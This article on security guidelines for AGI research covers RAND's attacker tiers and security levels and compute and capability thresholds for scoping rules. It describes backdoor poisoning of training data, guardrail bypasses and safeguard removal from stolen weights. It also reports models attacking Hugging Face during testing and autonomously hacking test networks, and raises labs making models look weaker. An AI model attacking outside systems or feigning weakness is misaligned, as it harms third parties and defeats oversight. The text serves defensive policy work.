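# Security guidelines for artificial general intelligence research, and how an international body could issue and enforce them

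## What security guidelines for AGI research are, and what they protect

Security guidelines for AGI research recommend how organisations trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should protect their work from theft and tampering, and everyone else from the systems they are testing. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though there is no agreed test for it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all named it as their goal. Much of the security advice for such companies comes from research organisations and national agencies. No international body yet issues binding security rules for AI research.

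### How a model is made, and what a thief would want

A current AI model is a neural network, made of simple processing units connected in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, recorded as a number called a weight. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, an algorithm runs the model through billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights when the model makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model with smaller, selected datasets and with rewards for good answers. Developers then build a system around the model, with a chat window, filters and perhaps a web browser. To answer a question, the system runs the user's text through the weights, a step called inference.

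A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build but almost nothing to copy, because the finished model is a set of files.

A model's weights are the obvious thing to steal. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes them as the end product of the developer's whole investment. Anyone who copies them can run the model immediately. Many of the model's safeguards are also stored in the weights, so a thief can remove them and distribute an unrestricted version.

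Algorithmic insights are harder to define. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the American research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes them as the new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. An insight may be a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code or a trick that fits in two sentences. It can be found in code, slides, chat messages and people's memories, and its value has little to do with its size. The central idea of the transformer, the design behind most leading models, is short enough for someone to learn by overhearing a phone call. A stolen insight is not a working model, and it may be useless to a thief who lacks chips, data and engineers. A thief who has them can use the insight to improve every model they train from then on. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved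 the computing power that a language model needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

Training data can leak, a risk that the Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025) covers, and an attacker can also tamper with it to change how a model behaves. Data, code and weights are all held in the data centre. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes an unprecedented concentration of value there. The chips need guarding because they are valuable and because their memory holds the weights while a model runs. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (draft, July 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), examines threats to such sites and gaps in their defences.

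AI companies sell their models' outputs, but rivals can use those outputs to train models of their own. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot by itself advance the state of the art, but it lets a follower catch up cheaply. Reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before its answer, are useful for distillation. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) described a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move such traces between models. Drafters of a guideline can hardly ask a company to withhold outputs it sells, but they can ask it to watch for customers who collect them in bulk.

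### Confidentiality, integrity and containment

A company could protect all of these assets from theft and still run an unsafe project, because safety also requires integrity and containment. Confidentiality means nobody accesses the assets without permission. Integrity means nobody secretly alters them. Containment means the model does no harm outside its development environment.

Confidentiality and integrity are goals of ordinary information security, which usually adds a third, availability, meaning that systems keep running. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that market incentives already protect availability, because companies lose revenue and customers when their systems go down. Containment is closer to the safety practices of laboratories that handle dangerous germs than to most office computer security.

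The distinction matters because a good measure for one aim can be useless for another. Locking down a model's weights prevents theft, but an attacker can still corrupt the model by leaving poisoned text on the open internet for the developer to collect. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In 2025, outside the laboratory, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails.

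An integrity check can also fail completely against theft. Before loading a weight file, staff can compute its digital fingerprint and compare it with the one on record. They will see a mismatch if anyone has changed even a single number, but not if someone has copied the whole file, because copying leaves the original unchanged.

A model can cause damage without being stolen. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI's own models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during internal testing in July 2026. A perfectly sealed test environment might have prevented that attack, but it would not stop a researcher from telling outsiders about a new training method.

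### From advice to duty

A guideline might recommend that developers keep track of every copy of a powerful model's weights, but a developer that ignored it would break no rule. A standard turns that advice into a specification that someone can check, such as what the register of copies must contain, how often staff compare it with what is on the servers, and what evidence an auditor gets to see. ISO/IEC 27001, a general standard for managing information security, works this way. A binding rule makes keeping the register a legal duty, and a company without one faces a penalty.

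*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple model in which companies try out different practices, best practices emerge, standards bodies draw on them, and the standards end up in law. The paper adds that, in reality, these steps often run in parallel.

An intergovernmental body is an organisation whose members are states, such as a United Nations agency or the International Atomic Energy Agency. The International Organization for Standardization (the ISO in ISO/IEC 27001) is not intergovernmental, because its members are national standards institutes. States can bind themselves by treaty, but the leading AGI projects belong to private companies, and a treaty will usually affect a company only once its own government has turned the treaty into national law.

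### Where the idea came from

AGI has been linked to international security since the term first appeared, which according to Schuett and colleagues was in Gubrud's article "Nanotechnology and international security". The prospect of AGI remained a fringe subject for years, and in 2023 they could find no independent effort to work out best practices for the organisations trying to build it.

In April and May 2023, a team from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to take a survey, and 51 responded. The survey asked them to rate 50 proposed practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though rating 20 of these was optional. A majority agreed with 49 of the 50 practices. Agreement reached 98% for several, including risk assessment before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits of models,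 and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults.

Those top scores went mostly to safety testing. Practices that bear directly on security did well too, though less well, and the general ones beat the specific ones:

| Proposed practice | Aim it mainly serves | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Have a plan for responding to security incidents | All three | 1.7 |
| Take adequate measures against espionage | Confidentiality | 1.6 |
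| Comply with security standards adapted to AGI | Confidentiality, integrity | 1.5 |
| Require two people for critical decisions, such as changes to training data | Integrity | 1.4 |
| Raise security with model capability, eventually to the level of intelligence agencies | Confidentiality | 1.4 |
| Contain dangerous models, for instance by cutting all network connections | Containment | 1.3 |
| Track all copies of powerful models' weights | Confidentiality | 1.3 |
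| Check the backgrounds of directors, executives and key employees | Confidentiality, integrity | 1.3 |

Schuett and colleagues chose people they regarded as leading experts, and they acknowledge a likely bias towards those they already knew. Their comparison between sectors rests on 25 respondents from AI companies and 13 each from academia and civil society. The survey is decent evidence that people close to the technology accepted these ideas in principle, including company staff, whose average rating was 1.54, against 1.16 among academics. It is not evidence that the measures work or that anyone would pay for them. The team did not ask respondents for their reasons. It is hard to disagree with "adequate measures" against anything, and the team suspects that the abstract wording raised agreement. It also suggests that later surveys include people from aviation, nuclear power and other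 safety-critical industries. None of the 33 respondents who let the team print their names gave a Chinese affiliation, which is a further gap for an international guideline.

More detailed work followed in 2024, when RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which set out the five security levels that later work has built on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended its approach to algorithmic insights in 2026. Banerjee and Aarne found no comparable framework for integrity. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for treaties and multilateral governance of AGI development, but warned that there was no reliable way to verify that states were keeping to such a treaty.

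### Why rules refer to "frontier models"

A rule has to identify the projects it covers, which the term "AGI" does poorly. Schuett and colleagues concede that their own definition is vague. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but the company has also used the looser "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which could include systems that aren't autonomous. A more basic problem is that all these definitions describe a finished product, while security has to be in place during the research, before anyone can tell whether the project has succeeded.

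Defining an AGI project by its stated goal works no better. Schuett and colleagues began with organisations whose stated goal was to build AGI, then had to add companies such as Microsoft and Meta because they did similar research. A company could avoid a law that used this test by rewriting its mission statement.

Drafters therefore tend to write "frontier model". Banerjee and Aarne apply the term "frontier" to general-purpose models that match the most capable ones at a given time. A regulator can at least estimate today whether a model qualifies, using test results or a proxy such as training compute or company revenue. Limiting the rules to frontier models also spares smaller projects costs that their limited risk would not justify. But the frontier moves. A model that can break into computer networks this year will still be able to do so in two years, when it no longer counts as a frontier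 model.

Terminology in American documents is now a separate problem. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording, and that SI has the same legal meaning as AI for now. In short, both terms cover any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, including spam filters. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

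Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean an intellect beyond the best human minds, and *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) pointed out that Trump was taking over an existing technical term. *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) covers a proposal in Congress to ban superintelligence, by which its sponsors mean one type of AI rather than AI in general. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found both terms in use on federal websites in December. NIST, whose voluntary standards matter most for security guidelines, is updating its communications to include the new term. In a federal document from after September 2026, "Super Intelligence" may therefore mean any AI system.

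## Attackers and the five security levels

A laboratory can only be secure against particular kinds of attacker. A locked server room stops a burglar but not an engineer who has taken a bribe. A guideline therefore has to specify the attacker before the measures, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the measures are enough. For example, the "adequate measures" against espionage in the 2023 survey could mean protection from an amateur hacker or from a foreign intelligence service.

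General security frameworks mostly let each organisation decide which attackers to defend against. RAND accepts that this is reasonable when a company that misjudges its attackers bears the loss itself. It works badly when the public bears part of the loss, as it would if a frontier model were stolen, because two companies can follow the same framework and end up with very different ideas of what counts as secure. *Securing AI Model Weights* therefore describes five kinds of attacker and the protection that should stop each one. However, a company may work through a fixed list like this and neglect a weakness specific to its own systems.

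### How RAND built the scale

The RAND team interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and eight of those worked in security. The rest came from national-security agencies, the security industry and independent AI research, along with two specialists in insider threats. With their help the team sorted attackers into five operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), according to what they can bring to a single operation:

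| Capacity | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state services, on standard operations | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million |
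| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

A draft standard for SL5, the highest security level, describes the top attacker in the same terms. OC5 operations are rare even for the strongest states, but RAND expects the leading services to manage more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

The budgets understate what a state can do. An intelligence service that already has hacking tools pays only the extra cost of using them again, while a criminal group may have to buy or build them. Insiders also fit the table poorly, since a disgruntled employee doesn't have the ten-person team or million-dollar budget listed for OC3. RAND put insiders in that category because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a criminal syndicate, though the measures only partly overlap.

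The team then listed 38 attack vectors, meaning ways to get at the weights or closer to them:

| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw the software's maker does not know about |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Planting a backdoor in a security product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a forgotten, less secure copy of the weights |
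| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Writing a prompt that makes the system run the attacker's code |
| Unusual routes to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that leak from equipment |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking in, or leaving a rigged device behind |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with code that the laboratory builds into its own |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing staff, or placing a spy in a job |

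Attackers have used the vast majority of these attack vectors in the real world. The team accepted a few others because most of the experts who commented thought them likely, or because several experts testified to cases that were not public. Some vectors require few resources. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The breach at LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years.

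Experts scored how feasible each vector was for each kind of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming that the victim was an average technology company. The team assigned most defences to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the vector being blocked. Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company concerned only about criminals can ignore them. The team then adjusted the lists with the experts to add overlapping defences.

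There is less evidence about the higher security levels. The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers and the first two levels, but they disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Many of the national-security experts said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so outsiders can't settle the disagreement by counting public cases. RAND offers its lists as a starting point for security teams, and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The lists cover only the theft of weights, not tampering or containment.

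### What each level adds

SL1 is roughly what a company gets by using modern cloud services sensibly. A company at this level restricts and logs access to sensitive files, turns on multifactor authentication and gives new staff basic security training. RAND advises such companies to use standard products, because a home-made security tool is more likely to introduce a flaw than to fix one.

SL2 mostly means applying basic security measures everywhere. A company at this level keeps weights on servers, never on laptops, monitors copies across its network and brings in outsiders to test its defences. The SL2 threat model still leaves out insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at this level.

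At SL3, staff have to assume that an attacker already has some access, perhaps as an employee. They reduce the attack surface, the set of points where someone could get at the system. Authorised users reach the weights only through a narrow software interface that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. Security staff watch continuously for unusual behaviour, and an elite outside team with access to the system's design and code tests it by attacking it. The company also checks its whole supply chain, including its air conditioners. Two independent layers of security protect the weights, so one failure does not expose them.

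SL4 moves the critical protections from software into hardware. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the system that stores the weights, and confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted in memory while the chips use them. SL4 also raises the number of independent layers to four, because a state service may hold many zero-days (flaws that the software's maker has not yet found or fixed). The company needs security staff who have dealt with intelligence agencies, and it must vet its investors as well as its employees.

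SL5 has eight layers. The weights stay on a network with no outside connection, except for copies in production use. The company makes its own hardware and software or buys from extremely reliable suppliers, and it provides personal security for executives and key staff. Engineers cannot plug in an outside device, even when doing so would fix a fault faster. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national-security agencies.

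### One laboratory, two attackers

Suppose a laboratory has reached SL3, and a criminal group of ten people wants its weights. The group tricks an engineer into opening an infected file and takes over the engineer's laptop, but finds no weights there. The engineer's account can run the model but cannot read the weight files, and wider access needs a colleague's approval. If the group finds a flaw in the software around the weights, it still faces a second layer of security. While it looks for a way through, it may touch a honeypot, a decoy system that exists only to raise an alarm. By now the group has spent months on one victim when other companies are easier to rob.

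A state service with 100 people can start from the same laptop and get much further. It uses one zero-day on the first layer and another on the second, which gives it control of the software that restricts copying. It can also edit the logs that would have shown the theft. Encryption protects the weights on disk, but they must be decrypted in memory for the model to run, so the service copies them from there. Two-person approval may also fail, because a service that can bribe, blackmail and plant job candidates may control both people.

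SL4 addresses each of these failures. A hardware limit on outgoing data still works after the software is compromised, hardware also protects the logs, and confidential computing protects the weights in memory. A stricter insider programme makes it harder to recruit two people, and the service has to break through four layers instead of two. More of the measures that worked against the criminals would not have helped. RAND points out that, in general, extra spending on defending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

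RAND's analysis mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state stealing in secret. Laboratories will find their weights significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power at home. An international guideline would have to cover those laboratories too, and some measures that work elsewhere, such as government background checks, are little use if the government itself is trying to steal the weights.

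### Where the leading laboratories stand

RAND did not publish a grade for any company, but many of its interviewees understood that organisations had already adopted many of the measures, especially those from the lower levels. *AI 2027*, a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, gives a more specific estimate. Its fictional leading company is at SL2 in early 2026 and is working towards SL3, with protection against states still far off. This estimate is an informed guess and is more than a year old.

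Better public evidence is hard to find, partly because companies have good reason not to describe their defences in detail. In their safety frameworks, they may state which attackers they intend to stop, but this does not show that their defences work. A lack of known breaches would also be weak evidence, since advanced attackers usually go undetected for years. Some leaks are already known. By 2024 RAND had counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, whose weights had leaked irreversibly, citing cases at Meta and the French company Mistral. Anyone who says today that a given laboratory is "at SL3" is relying on that laboratory's word or on inside knowledge.

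### When the attacker is a machine

RAND measured attackers in people, months and dollars because in 2024 an attacker generally had to find more skilled people to gain more skill. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) put that assumption in doubt. The institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had built Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network so far. In earlier networks, the testers had planted a weakness for the model to find. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy had no planted route, and its design had undergone a security review.

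OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network without human help in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of about $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429, and that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations.

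On RAND's scale, $168 and a few hours are within an amateur's means. But the test favoured the attacker in several ways, so it does not show that any amateur can now rob an AI laboratory.

A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though no login credentials. They were in roughly the position of an intruder who already has a foothold, so the result is little evidence of whether they could break in from outside. It still matters for a laboratory at SL3, which is supposed to withstand people who are already inside.

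The lack of human defenders is a bigger limitation, because much of SL3 depends on people noticing an intruder. Zero Energy had automated controls but no security team watching and responding. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, suggests that the models are weaker at evading detection than at other parts of an attack. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on Irregular's individual tasks in attacking networks and in finding and exploiting flaws, but 52% on evading detection, where GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

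The institute had also switched off the safeguards that make a model refuse to help with hacking. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to get around those safeguards. The safeguards should therefore stop many amateurs, but they would not stop a state that has trained its own model, or a thief who has stolen the weights and removed the safeguards.

Even with these allowances, parts of the scale look out of date. RAND called for four layers at SL4 partly because state services have large numbers of zero-days. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of them, some decades old. Headcount has also become a poor guide to what an attacker can do. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* describes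 a state operation in which people set the objectives and Anthropic's Claude did the scouting, break-ins and data collection through thousands of small tasks, at a scale no human team could have matched.

RAND's scores refer to a single operation, but low cost also lets attackers try repeatedly, which raises the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 87% for a hundred attempts. At $168 each, a hundred attempts cost $16,800, a small fraction of a criminal syndicate's budget. The true chance would be lower, because defenders who catch one attempt will look out for the next. But laboratories can no longer count on repeated attacks being too expensive.

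So far, attacks outside the laboratory have grown in number more than they have changed in nature. In late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a "marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) attributes the rise largely to freely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap models. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. This fits the forecast in the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals.

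Defenders have started to use the same models. Anthropic gave technology companies early access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers exploited them. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month this autumn, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The AI Security Institute used AI agents to attack a test copy of its own research platform. It assumed an attacker who already had a researcher's access and wanted other people's data, much like the insider in RAND's OC3. The weaknesses the agents found also applied to the live platform. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that an automated defender cut AI attackers' success rate to between 0% and 55%, depending on the set-up. Alias Robotics sells security products, so these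 results need independent confirmation, and a 55% success rate would still leave a laboratory poorly protected.

AI companies have a particular advantage here because they can use their strongest models on their own systems before anyone outside can buy access. They lose this advantage if someone steals those models or a rival catches up.

Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, even with the same tools (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the victim's server, but a company whose own agent crashes it suffers the kind of outage it was trying to prevent. After finding a flaw, defenders also have to fix it on every machine.

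The new results weaken the case for the attacker categories more than the case for the security levels. They bear most directly on the four categories of ordinary digital intrusion, which contain 15 of RAND's 38 attack vectors. AI may also help with bribery, blackmail and burglary, but those attacks still need people on the ground, and states have more people for this than other attackers do. Drafters could keep the five levels, define each attacker by what they can do rather than by staff and budget, and have experts rescore the vectors as models improve. RAND expected some of its scores to change substantially.

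New scores would probably move some measures to lower security levels, so that a laboratory worried only about criminals would need protections that RAND reserved for defence against states. The measures most likely to move are those that do not depend on having better software than the attacker. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, argues that defenders cannot stay ahead indefinitely through digital skill alone. Isolated networks and hardware limits on outgoing data rely less on that skill, but they do not remove the need for it. RAND's list of attack vectors includes digital access to networks with no outside connection.

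## Which projects and models the guidelines would cover

A scope clause determines whether the guideline applies to a company, which the company has to know before it can work out which security level it needs. The clause sets a test and assigns someone to do the measuring. Lawmakers and researchers have used or proposed tests based on a model's training compute, the company's revenue, the model's measured capability, and the company's use of the model for its own AI research.

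### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication. Developers can estimate the total before training starts from the size of the model and the amount of data. This makes training compute suitable for a security rule, because a laboratory can put protections in place before there is a model to steal.

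The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can contest this. As Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, explains, the European Commission also treats 10²³ operations as a sign that a model producing text, images or video is general-purpose in the first place. American states have chosen a higher line and added a revenue test:

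| Law | Compute line | Revenue line |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ (systemic risk), 10²³ (general-purpose) | None |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million a year |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | $500 million a year |

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The compute threshold defines a frontier model, and the revenue threshold determines which developers count as large and have the heaviest duties. Illinois's SB 315 is similar. It takes effect at the start of 2027 and also singles out large frontier developers.

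Developers count the operations themselves, and outsiders can hardly check the counts because most laboratories keep their figures secret. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of these counts, had put Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After Anthropic released information about its training, he lowered that estimate in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. The unit is also inconsistent, because an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one, although it is less precise and chips can do it faster.

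### How fast a fixed line goes out of date

Drafters use compute as a proxy for capability, but developers keep getting more capability from the same compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, and assumed that the score rises with the logarithm of training compute:

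C = k log F + b

Here C is the capability score, F is the training compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms. The value of k averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given score therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six.

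At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁶ / 6², or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, in two years. The number needed will fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ after about 15 months. In two years, a developer who stays just under a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ could build a model that would take 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations today.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Depending on the Llama family, the estimates ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold. A second method, which follows the models with the best algorithms instead of the highest scores, gave about ninefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects lower estimates from the research group Epoch AI, from Gundlach and colleagues, and from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The same calculation gives these results for each:

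| Estimate | Gain per year | Needed after two years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (halving every eight months) | 2.8× | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 27 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3× | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| Amodei's guess in 2025 | 4× | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 20 months |
| Ho and colleagues, main estimate | 6× | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| Ho and colleagues, second method | 9× | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 13 months |

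The calculation assumes that a better algorithm helps small and large training runs equally. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many don't. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. The savings would then shrink as developers moved to smaller runs, and the compute needed would fall more slowly than the table suggests. But even at the slowest rate in the table, the line would be ten times too high in little over two years, and negotiating a treaty can easily take longer.

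The problem already affects current models. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to backslashN, the company clarified that this count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. Nesov notes that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could still have exceeded 10²⁶ operations, because the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

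A rule that covers models one by one would therefore miss many frontier models, even at a company whose largest model is covered. Drafters can avoid this by applying the guideline to all of a developer's frontier models once the developer has trained any model above the threshold.

They can also lower the compute threshold. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ FLOPs threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, and that Anthropic had been proposing 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers since June. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

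David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs is about a hundred times below the leading models and would burden smaller developers, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports. His comparison may hold for the largest models, but according to Kaplan, most of this year's Claude models are less than ten times above the proposed threshold.

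Sacks is right that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover more than the largest companies. An Nvidia H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it achieves 40% of that, a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about seven million chip-hours, which would cost $14 million to $21 million at $2 to $3 an hour. A well-funded start-up can afford that. The threshold would also go out of date just as fast as the old one, so it should go in an annex that experts can revise without renegotiating a treaty.

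### Revenue and spending

Revenue is easier to verify than compute, because accountants already audit it. A revenue threshold also spares start-ups the cost of compliance. But a laboratory funded by investors or a state can build a frontier model without selling anything. Even at a company with customers, a model is worth stealing well before its sales appear in the accounts.

SB 27, a bill introduced in California in December 2026, uses a spending test instead. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it applies to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, including chips and staff pay, and have trained at least one model above 10²⁵ operations. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. A spending test can identify a laboratory before its first sale, but it misses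 anyone who gets close to the frontier cheaply, as the Chinese company DeepSeek claimed to have done with its R1 model in January 2025. It also misses anyone who steals a model and so has spent nothing on training.

### Measured capability

Testing what a model can do is the most direct approach, and it can detect gains that other measures miss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan considers loss a far better guide to capability than total training compute. But pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. On Ho and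 colleagues' original scale, the gap between them equals about 16 months of average progress at the frontier.

Only the developer can measure loss, and two laboratories' results are comparable only if both use the same text. Outside groups can calculate capability scores from published benchmarks or run their own tests, as the UK AI Security Institute does. Under either measure, a company that wants to avoid the rules has a reason to make its model look weak. Kaplan, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, warns that a laboratory could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. He adds that capability scores can also be manipulated, but that doing so is harder.

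An average score can also hide how good a model is at the skill that matters. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better at coding than their overall scores predicted, and worse on a test that used images. For a security guideline, a hacking test is more useful than an average over 38 benchmarks. Capability tests also come too late to protect a model during training, so they work better for adding models that a compute threshold missed than as the only test.

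### Use inside the laboratory

Laboratories use their own models, including unreleased ones, to build the next generation. A rule that takes effect when a product goes on sale would not cover a model used only inside the company. Such a model may also be the most valuable to steal, since a rival could use it for research immediately.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to check the figures. But estimates of AI's role differ even for the same company. The evaluation group METR estimated that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research over the past year. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's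 acceleration*, puts the share below 50%, arguing that researchers also need chips to test their ideas and that Anthropic had reason to give them more. A clause that took effect once AI accounted for half of the acceleration would therefore cover Anthropic by METR's estimate but not by Tadepalli's.

Computing time is easier to count. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job and the chip-hours it used, and that auditors work out how much of that time went into making AI more capable. They accept that companies could cheat a basic version of this system, but argue that extra checks could keep the error to about 6%. Companies could also relabel their research as safety work or product development. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some harmless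 work by mistake than miss real capability research.

Both proposals are meant to slow AI development, so their tests need a percentage. A security guideline can use the simpler test of whether the developer uses an unreleased frontier model for its own AI research.

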